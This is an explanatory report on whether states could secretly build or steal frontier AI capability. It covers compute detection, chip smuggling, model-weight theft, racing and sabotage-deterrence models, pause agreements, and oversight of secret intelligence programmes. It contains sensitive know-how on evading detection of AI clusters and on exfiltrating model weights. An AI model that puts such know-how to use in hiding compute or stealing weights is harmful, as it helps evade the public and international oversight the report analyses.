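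Private groups now do monitoring that once required an intelligence service, which makes a large AI cluster harder to hide from the public. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions that another firm, SemiAnalysis, sells similar information to businesses. In 2025 a campaign group, the Southern Environmental Law Center, photographed xAI's Colossus from the air and counted 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for a permit to run 15.

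A rival intelligence service can do all this with better satellites, and can also intercept communications and recruit insiders. It would very likely find a single 300-megawatt site, but might not learn what the site was for. A legislature controls the budget, so the government would have to hide the spending from it. Hiding $7 billion or more would probably mean telling a few senior members and swearing them to secrecy.

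### Research on verifying AI agreements

Most research on finding hidden clusters comes from people who want states to agree on limits for AI and need a way to catch cheats. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It covers only large-scale AI, defined here as work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Inspectors would have to check that a state had told the truth about its declared computing, had accounted for everything its known data centres did, and had no hidden ones.

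Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One would use security features built into the chips. Two would attach separate devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure physical quantities such as power use. The last three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and each state's own intelligence work. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images less robust, so they include them only as a supplement.

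The layers that depend on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. A cheating state would also choose the part of the system least likely to catch it. Koopmanschap and Barten think that part is the search for hidden sites, which they expect to fail first as the computing needed for dangerous models falls.

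Without an agreement, rivals won't let each other attach devices to their chips or interview their staff. In 2026 they mainly have the sixth layer, their own intelligence work, and outsiders can't judge how effective it is.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI. It estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that China, if it started a year before the deal, could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

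These percentages come to between 20,000 and 280,000 H100 equivalents, based on the world total of about 20 million in the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used. The top of that range is larger than Colossus. The project's median is much higher, at 1.5 million, because the scenario is set in a future with many more chips. One of the project's researchers says this figure doesn't yet account for detection.

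### The missing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten give the best public upper limit on a hidden cluster. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. (These are probably H100 equivalents, because *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* cites about the same total from Epoch AI in that unit.) Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search, enough for five clusters the size of Colossus. A single owner would need all the missing chips to reach that limit, which is very unlikely.

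Smuggling explains some of the gap. US export controls ban the sale of the best AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. The first starts from known cases, which total nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It makes deductions for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales up on the assumption that investigators had found roughly a quarter of the smuggling, to reach about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the amount each one sells, and gives about 700,000. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both depend heavily on guesses about smuggling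 that nobody has observed.

Two cases make up about nine tenths of the known total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia looked for the chips in late 2025, it couldn't find about 50,000 of them (Grunewald, 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the known total falls by almost two fifths, though Epoch AI had allowed for this possibility in its model.

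Trade records provide independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents.

Some smuggling has links to the Chinese state. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that banned chips turned up at a government-owned company, although Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket". US officials also suspect a former Megaspeed executive of being a Chinese spy. Grunewald, citing The Information, writes that people who know the executive say this person helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China.

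But most known buyers are companies that want the chips for themselves. China Economic Review's *Secret supply chains* (2026) repeats an allegation that DeepSeek trained models on smuggled Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia. A secret state project would have to compete with such companies or take chips from them. If it got a tenth of Epoch AI's 660,000 and put them in one place, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about six weeks. The cluster would still be less than a twentieth the size of the largest company site of late 2026.

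Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. When Grunewald wrote in early November 2026, this was generally legal even for banned chips, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. He estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Nobody outside the industry knows how much is rented, and the analysis of cloud rentals gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses this capacity unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

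An intelligence service could rent this way through a front company, but it would have to trust the data centre's owner. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 per cent of them, measured by investment. A Chinese agency renting abroad would therefore often have a landlord subject to American courts.

### Using what the companies have built

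It would be much easier for the US government to use a publicly known cluster than to hide a new one. It already does this by contract through Amazon's classified cloud. An agency could also take a small share of an ordinary commercial site. About 2 per cent of Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days, and neither satellite images nor electricity readings could show whose program those chips were running.

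To build or take over a large AI cluster, a state would need to involve very few companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some engineers at the cloud company would know about the arrangement, but they already work with confidential customers.

If a company refused, a government could use the law to compel it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make companies fill defence orders before other orders. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 tells all organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work and keep it secret. Companies can stay silent about legal orders for years. Under a programme called PRISM, the NSA began collecting data from American internet companies in 2007, and the public learned of it only when Snowden leaked documents about it in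 2013.

The best recent example of this power over AI companies is from June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes these events, which happened even though June's executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

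The government stopped a leading company from selling its best products for nearly three weeks, without a new law. This is strong evidence that the government has leverage over such companies, since a company that has been through this once has good reason to agree to quieter requests. It is weaker evidence that a state could take over a company in secret, because the Commerce Department blocked the models but didn't take them for its own use, and the public knew as soon as they became unavailable.

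The government could not take over most of the AI industry in secret, because millions of people and businesses would lose their AI services. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a national project could gather about 27 million H100 equivalents by pooling American chips and do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, 600 times as much as Grok 4's training run. Even an openly announced project would struggle to keep its work from foreign spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and AI company executives, warns that setting up and securing one "wouldn't be easy".

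### Stealing a finished model

The cheapest way to get a frontier model is to steal its weights, the trained values of its parameters. A model the size of Llama 3.1 takes up 810 billion bytes and fits on one portable drive. Over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, the transfer would take:

810 × 10⁹ × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second ≈ 6,500 seconds, or under two hours

A thief might send a million bytes a second, hoping to go unnoticed in the normal traffic, and finish in nine or ten days. The best models of 2026 may be several times larger, which would add only days or weeks.

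The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes how attackers could copy a model's weights out through the main network or the separate one that administrators use. They could also tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before it is installed. Operators can limit how much data leaves the building as a defence, but a model that serves customers has to send out a constant stream of answers. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

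An agency that stole a trained model could run it while leaving almost none of the traces of a large cluster. One copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 fits in the memory of 16 H100 chips, or two servers. Running a few hundred copies would take several thousand chips and several megawatts, which is still too small for satellites to find reliably.

However, stealing a model would not put an intelligence service ahead of the company that built it, and the model would soon be out of date. The service would lack the training methods and computing power to build a successor. To keep up, it would have to steal every new model, and each theft would give the company another chance to catch it.

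## What would a hidden lead do to competition between states?

A state that can't see its rivals' computers may miss a real lead and carry on as before until the leader uses its advantage or the secret gets out. It may also fear a lead that doesn't exist and race against a rival that is actually behind, as the United States did twice in the early Cold War.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

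Western observers first saw the Soviet Union's Bison bomber in 1954. It seemed almost as capable as the American B-52, and it appeared in surprising numbers at the Soviet Aviation Day display in 1955. According to the usual account, the same aircraft circled back out of sight and passed the crowd again. Analysts later blamed this deception for the "bomber gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in heavy bombers (CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*).

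In 1957 US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers by 1959. A year later they expected only 100 to 150, according to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son and aide. The real force was probably close to the lower estimate. The United States eventually built 744 B-52s.

By July 1956, the White House had good evidence against the bomber gap. American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases that month, and none had any Bison bombers. *Metz, France*, a museum's online history, describes how the White House used the photographs to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s. But officials couldn't explain the CIA's new figures to Congress without exposing the U-2, so the controversy continued, and American secrecy helped a false belief about Soviet strength survive.

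The missile gap was a much bigger error. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Around 1960, US agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961, and the head of Air Force intelligence favoured the high end of that range (State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*). Analysts later concluded that the Soviet Union had deployed its first-generation missile on only four launchers (later estimate on the State Department's website).

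| | Estimate at the time | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet heavy bombers and tankers, 1959 | 250 to 450 | 100 to 150 (revised estimate) |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles, 1961 | 140 to 200 | 4 |

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, but intelligence estimates he received as president showed that it was a myth (CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*). By then the United States had 40 intercontinental ballistic missiles, ten times as many as the Soviet Union, yet it increased its force to more than 1,000 by 1965. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the build-up to the American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead. Khrushchev's bluff thus left his country facing a larger force than it might otherwise have faced, and many historians think he put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up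 the difference.

A recent experiment also suggests that competitors take more risks when they think they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. The game is weak evidence of how governments behave, but the missile gap suggests that they can react similarly.

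### The 2016 meeting on supercomputers

American officials have worried about making the same kind of error with supercomputers. In June 2016 China announced TaihuLight, which was nearly three times as fast as the previous record holder, another Chinese machine. That September the NSA and the Department of Energy brought together about 60 specialists in Maryland, with 40 from government, ten from industry, and ten from universities and other organisations. NSA and DOE's *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016) sets out their conclusions.

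The participants judged that China had almost caught up with the United States, and many thought it could lead as early as 2020. They also considered what would happen if China used better supercomputers to design a new weapon and the United States could not work out what the weapon could do. In that case, they saw "a serious possibility of over- or under-estimating the threat". Either error could send research money to the wrong places and lead the government to respond badly to world events. In a 2012 assessment, ODNI had called the effects of supercomputing on national security "difficult to estimate".

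Intentions were as hard to judge as capabilities. Participants who knew Chinese researchers said these researchers saw computing mainly as a way to make their country richer. But programs that simulate nuclear reactors and jet engines are similar to those weapons designers need.

The participants knew a lot about the subject, but many also stood to gain from the "surge" in government spending they recommended. Feldman (2017), in *The DOE and NSA Construct Doomsday Scenario for American HPC*, thought Americans tended to exaggerate Chinese achievements in supercomputing, possibly to attract such money. He pointed out that three Energy Department machines already under construction would beat TaihuLight. One of them, Summit, took first place in the TOP500 in 2018.

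The forecast for 2020 is harder to check because the leading Chinese centres stopped submitting their machines. If the reports of two Chinese exascale computers in 2021 are right, the participants' forecast was off by only about a year. So Feldman may have been right about their motives even if he was wrong about China.

### A model of racing under secrecy

The gaps of the 1950s might suggest that rivals should always know as much as possible about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that this isn't necessarily true. In their mathematical model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

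- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- μ is the highest possible capability. When it is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- *s* is a team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. After a disaster, everyone gets 0. The teams are in a Nash equilibrium when each has chosen the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices.

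Suppose two teams have full enmity (*e* = 1), with μ = 2. Team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.2.

If the teams know nothing, not even their own capabilities, a team that lowers its safety level from 1 by, say, 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ μ, or 0.005. But it also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain only equals the loss, so both teams stay at complete safety. A wins by 0.6 to 0.2, and there is no disaster.

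If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is:

*s* = *c* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1) = *c* ÷ 2

Stronger teams can take more precautions because they will probably win anyway. Team A chooses a precaution level of 0.8 and team B chooses 0.6. A wins by 0.8 to 0.6, with a 20 per cent risk of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, B realises that it can win only by taking fewer precautions than A. With full enmity, B considers losing to A as bad as a disaster, so it would give up all precautions to reach a score of 1.2. A has to match that score, which leaves it with a safety level of only 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 and a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

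The result changes if B is much weaker, with a capability of 0.4. If A knows this, it can be completely safe and still win, but otherwise it chooses 0.8 as before and takes a needless 20 per cent risk.

| What the teams know | Risk if B has 1.2 | Risk if B has 0.4 | Average risk for random capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 60% | 0% | 42% |

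Knowing a rival's capability raises the average risk because close races are common. Two random teams have capabilities within 1 of each other three quarters of the time, and when both know this, the average risk is 56 per cent.

A hidden lead corresponds to the middle row, so in this example secrecy makes the race somewhat safer, but with other values it can make the race more dangerous. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the average risk is 78 per cent if each of the two teams knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can interfere with building the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

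### What luck does to the result

In the model above, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for research, where a weaker competitor may get lucky. In their version, two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, and the first state wins with probability:

exp(*mk*₁) ÷ (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

Here *m* is decisiveness, or how reliably the state with the better score wins. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6, and 98 per cent if it is 20.

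Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plotted, the switch came at *m* = 6. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves the odds only slightly, so even close rivals mostly stay careful. States that discover a wide gap between them also compete less. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe similarly found that a laggard that isn't very capable won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader (*Safety Not Guaranteed*).

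Nobody knows how much of an advantage the winner of a race for advanced AI would gain. Companies have overtaken one another repeatedly, and customers still pay for models that are a few months behind, which suggests the advantage would be small. It would be much larger if the first state to build a certain system could use it to stop everyone else. People who expect that have a better case for secrecy than people who expect AI to spread like other technologies.

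Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their findings with historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States was close behind and hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, without provoking its rivals into a race. But these selected examples don't test the model, and secrecy did cause a race in the case of the missile gap.

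### Would a hidden lead make its holder more careful?

The best argument for hiding a lead is that it gives the leader more time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and gets much of its progress by learning what the leader has already discovered. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to learn and needs about 12 months to catch up. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research provides only about a fifth of its initial progress. If the leader could keep all its discoveries secret, catching up would take:

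6 months ÷ 0.2 = 30 months

The leader could spend the extra time testing its systems. But Gan took the six- and twelve-month figures from a scenario, so the result only illustrates how much secrecy might help.

A leader would use the time this way only if it knew it was ahead. Team A took a needless risk against a much weaker rival because it couldn't see that rival's capability. Similarly, the United States had a large hidden lead over Germany during the Manhattan Project, but fear of a German bomb drove the work for years. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to act, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

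Secrecy can also make discovery more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which a rival's estimate of when a weapons programme will be finished predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. A state that discovers a nearly finished AI project would have little time to check what it had found. However, disclosure need not cause a crisis. LineShine's debut in 2026 caused little alarm, partly because specialists already believed China had such machines.

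Racing and secrecy may also reinforce each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research and would encourage secrecy, which would make public debate about the risks harder. Officials might then accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI because they thought falling behind would be worse.

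Sharing the technology itself is very different from revealing who is ahead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they all published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow down to 69 months, the pace that is best for them jointly. States are unlikely to go that far. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more modest bargain, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. But whether this works depends on the gap between them, so the leader could not keep its lead hidden.

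### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another by threatening sabotage. If one state tried to build an AI that could dominate the rest, its rivals would disrupt the project with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that the AI Futures Project has also discussed such threats as a way to sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

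The threat works only if a secret project is likely enough to be discovered. Gan's other paper includes illustrative payoffs that can be used to work out how likely. A state gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret project that succeeds and 1.0 from one that its rival catches in time. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, cheating doesn't pay when:

1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5

This gives *p* ≥ 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent. Gan assumed that the rival would respond by restarting its own programme. If the rival instead destroyed the cheating state's project and left that state with nothing, 22 per cent would be enough.

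So deterrence can work even if a rival would miss most secret projects. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about an AI that could dominate other states, which would be worth far more than 3.2. If success were worth 10, a state that expected to lose everything when caught would cheat unless the chance of detection was at least 75 per cent. Sabotage therefore requires the best intelligence against the projects it is meant to stop.

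A rival could easily miss a project split across small sites or hidden inside a commercial data centre. To be safe, it would have to threaten every large commercial data centre, and that threat would hardly be credible in peacetime.

Successful sabotage also takes much more information than detection. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, relied on detailed knowledge of the equipment at one plant, but Iran replaced the broken machines. An attack on an AI project would have to come before training ended, because afterwards the developer could keep copies of the model elsewhere.

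The threat of sabotage gives states another reason to hide their projects. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a nuclear weapon through a secret programme, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. An attacker might also hit an ordinary data centre because it wrongly believed the site held a secret project. An imaginary lead caused wasteful spending in the 1950s, and under a policy of sabotage one could start a war.

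Supporters could reply that states might agree to make their projects visible. Deterrence would then depend on inspections, and so would the agreements proposed in 2026 to slow AI development.

### Agreements to slow down

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). In September Amodei publicly called for slower development, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. By then 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect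 the companies already ahead.

On 29 September, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Because the signatories are companies, it also has little bearing on computers that governments run for themselves.

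The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes much further. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

Two papers by Fudenberg and Koh show why hidden capacity threatens such plans. Fudenberg and Koh model companies but think their results may also apply to the United States and China. In *Racing to Ruin*, each company wants to stop if its rival does. But if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, both may be afraid to stop first, and in some outcomes they race until disaster is certain. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each side to wait until the other has stopped.

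*Cooperating against Catastrophe* calculates how far a cheat can get before anyone notices. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and both sides have agreed to keep to that pace. If one secretly goes at full speed and its rival notices after a year, it has gained:

12 months × (1 − 0.5) = 6 months of full-speed progress

When the danger of disaster is moderate, the agreement can hold only if this delay is short enough, though restraint can be worthwhile despite a long delay if the danger is very high. In the model, a company's secret progress becomes visible when it releases a product, which it has to do to make money. An intelligence agency can use an AI model for years without releasing it, so the delay could be much longer.

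Gan adds that an agreement gets harder to maintain over time, because both sides keep installing chips even if they stop developing better AI. The later a follower starts cheating, the more computing power it has and the less time it needs to catch up.

| Months since the pause began | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months |
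| 24 | 5.7 months |

At 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs as much as the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's main example, a voluntary agreement therefore works for less than 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, but Plan A's pause would last 60.

Undeclared state computers would make the problem worse, perhaps by more than their number suggests. Gan assumes that the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power. A hidden project with 1 per cent of a leading programme's research computing would then move at 10 per cent of its speed:

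√0.01 × 60 months = 6 months of full-speed progress

So even a project this small could make up the follower's whole six-month deficit during a five-year pause. This estimate ignores the growth in computing power, and a very small cluster might not be able to train a frontier model. But it suggests that inspectors can't dismiss a hidden cluster just because it holds a tiny share of the world's chips.

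Koopmanschap and Barten's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check that states keep to limits on AI research, including some aimed at covert work. But it leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what should happen if one catches the other cheating.

Intelligence agencies would have good reason to keep inspectors out. A codebreaking device can't train a language model, but an inspector might have to examine it to confirm this, and could learn which ciphers the agency attacks. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security. Gan's model leaves out this risk, so even 19 months may be too optimistic for an agreement that covers intelligence agencies.

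Negotiators could exempt intelligence sites, but that would give each side an obvious place to cheat. They could also limit the electricity that exempt sites use, which outsiders can estimate without entering them. The limit would have to be low, because the NSA's 65-megawatt Utah site alone could power enough late-2026 chips to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 days.

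## Who could oversee a secret lead?

An intelligence agency would resist foreign inspectors, so the people most likely to oversee a secret American AI programme are other Americans. Federal law gives some of them a right to know about it, but the president can strongly influence how many find out. Some would be unable to stop the programme even if they knew everything about it.

### Who has a right to know

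The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The committees, which include about 40 of the 535 members of Congress, question officials in secret and can subpoena documents. The duty to inform them would cover any cluster or model that an agency used for intelligence, although the act doesn't mention computers. The act also calls for "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, and presidents have used that phrase to justify telling fewer people.

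A special rule applies to covert actions, which are secret operations to influence events abroad. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight" about them: the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. Collecting intelligence doesn't count as covert action, so the full committees should be told about an AI system that broke codes. The president might tell only the Gang of Eight about one that spread propaganda abroad.

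The defence subcommittees of the two appropriations committees control most of the money. A project costing billions would be hard to fund without them, though it could look like an ordinary cloud contract in the budget. The Pentagon can also "waive" normal reporting for its most sensitive programmes and tell only the senior members of the four defence committees.

Each large intelligence agency has an inspector general, who investigates waste and lawbreaking within it. The inspector general for the whole intelligence community can see almost everything, but the director of national intelligence can block an investigation to protect vital national security interests. The director must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general. Trump removed about 17 across the government in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.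 A judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

The eleven judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approve surveillance inside the United States and the rules for handling some of what the NSA collects. They could restrict how a model used Americans' messages, but an agency doesn't need their permission to buy chips or train a model. Ordinary courts can hear other challenges, but a plaintiff has to show harm. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the agency had intercepted their messages or was about to.

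| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Programmes and budgets, in secret sessions | Activities and spending, if Congress passes a law |
| Gang of Eight | Covert actions too sensitive for the full committees | Nothing directly |
| Defence appropriators | Secret budget lines | Funding, if both chambers agree |
| Inspectors general | Most records of the agencies they cover | Nothing directly |
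| Surveillance court | Applications and rules for surveillance | Unlawful surveillance |
| Ordinary courts | What plaintiffs can prove or the government hands over | Any unlawful programme, in principle |

### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without a warrant if it suspected a link to terrorism. The agency also collected records of Americans' phone calls and emails in bulk. Its cover name for the programme was Stellar Wind.

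The first congressional briefing came three weeks later and was for four people: the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. Only the presiding judge on the surveillance court knew. One Justice Department lawyer wrote the early legal opinions without his immediate superior knowing. The NSA's own inspector general did not get access until August 2002.

Members who knew could do little with the information. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities," he wrote. He kept a sealed copy as a record. A member of the Gang of Eight who heard about a secret AI model would have the same problem with a harder subject.

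The effective resistance came from inside the executive branch. In March 2004 new lawyers at the Justice Department concluded that part of the programme was illegal, and the acting attorney general refused to approve it. Bush renewed it anyway. He changed it only after senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. The *New York Times* revealed the warrantless interception to the public in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year. By early 2007 the surveillance court had taken over supervision.

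According to a draft history by the NSA's inspector general, which Snowden leaked, about 3,000 people had received clearance for Stellar Wind by January 2007. So a secret AI project could employ thousands of people without most of its overseers finding out. The project's cost might be a better safeguard. Stellar Wind cost roughly $146 million over five years, according to the same draft, and the hardware for the original Colossus cost nearly fifty times as much. Appropriators would be much more likely to notice spending on that scale.

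### Britain's committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament, whom the prime minister nominates. It examines the agencies' spending, policies and some past operations, but it can't cut off their money. Ministers can withhold sensitive information from the committee, and the prime minister can have passages removed from its reports. In 2018 the committee ended an inquiry into the treatment of detainees early because the government wouldn't let it question the officers it wanted to hear from. British judges must approve most interception warrants that ministers sign, but they don't approve computer purchases.

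### The 2024 rules and what is left of them

In October 2024 President Joe Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 on AI, with a separate framework for how agencies could use it. The framework banned a few uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Agencies also had to keep humans involved in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, they had to assess the risks, test the system and list it in an annual inventory. Agencies could waive some requirements if they recorded why.

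These rules covered how agencies used AI. They did not require an agency to tell anyone outside the executive branch how many chips it had or how large a model it was training, so they would have been a weak safeguard against a hidden lead.

In June 2026 President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The 2024 framework depended on the earlier memorandum, so it presumably lapsed too. According to Prokerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026), the new memorandum calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and for accountability under the "Constitutional chain of command". That chain leads to the president, so accountability under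 it does not inform Congress or the courts.

Critics and defenders of the change compare it with different earlier policies. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (EPIC, 2026), from a civil liberties group, dismisses the promises to respect constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service". *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the June directives as more cautious than the administration's earlier policy of leaving AI companies alone. Both can be right, because the new rules seem looser than Biden's and stricter than Trump's in 2025.

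Older laws still applied in December 2026, including the surveillance statutes and the Constitution's limits on searches. Congress had also adopted a policy of human control over nuclear weapons. The Pentagon had a directive on autonomous weapons, which Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) expected the Pentagon to update soon. Congress would not learn from any of these that an agency had a better model than the public knew about.

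### The NSA as user and examiner

The NSA uses frontier models and helps decide how the government treats them. Under the June 2026 order on early access, its director consults other offices and then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agency also helps run classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, noted in a letter that the director can decide when to share the results with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

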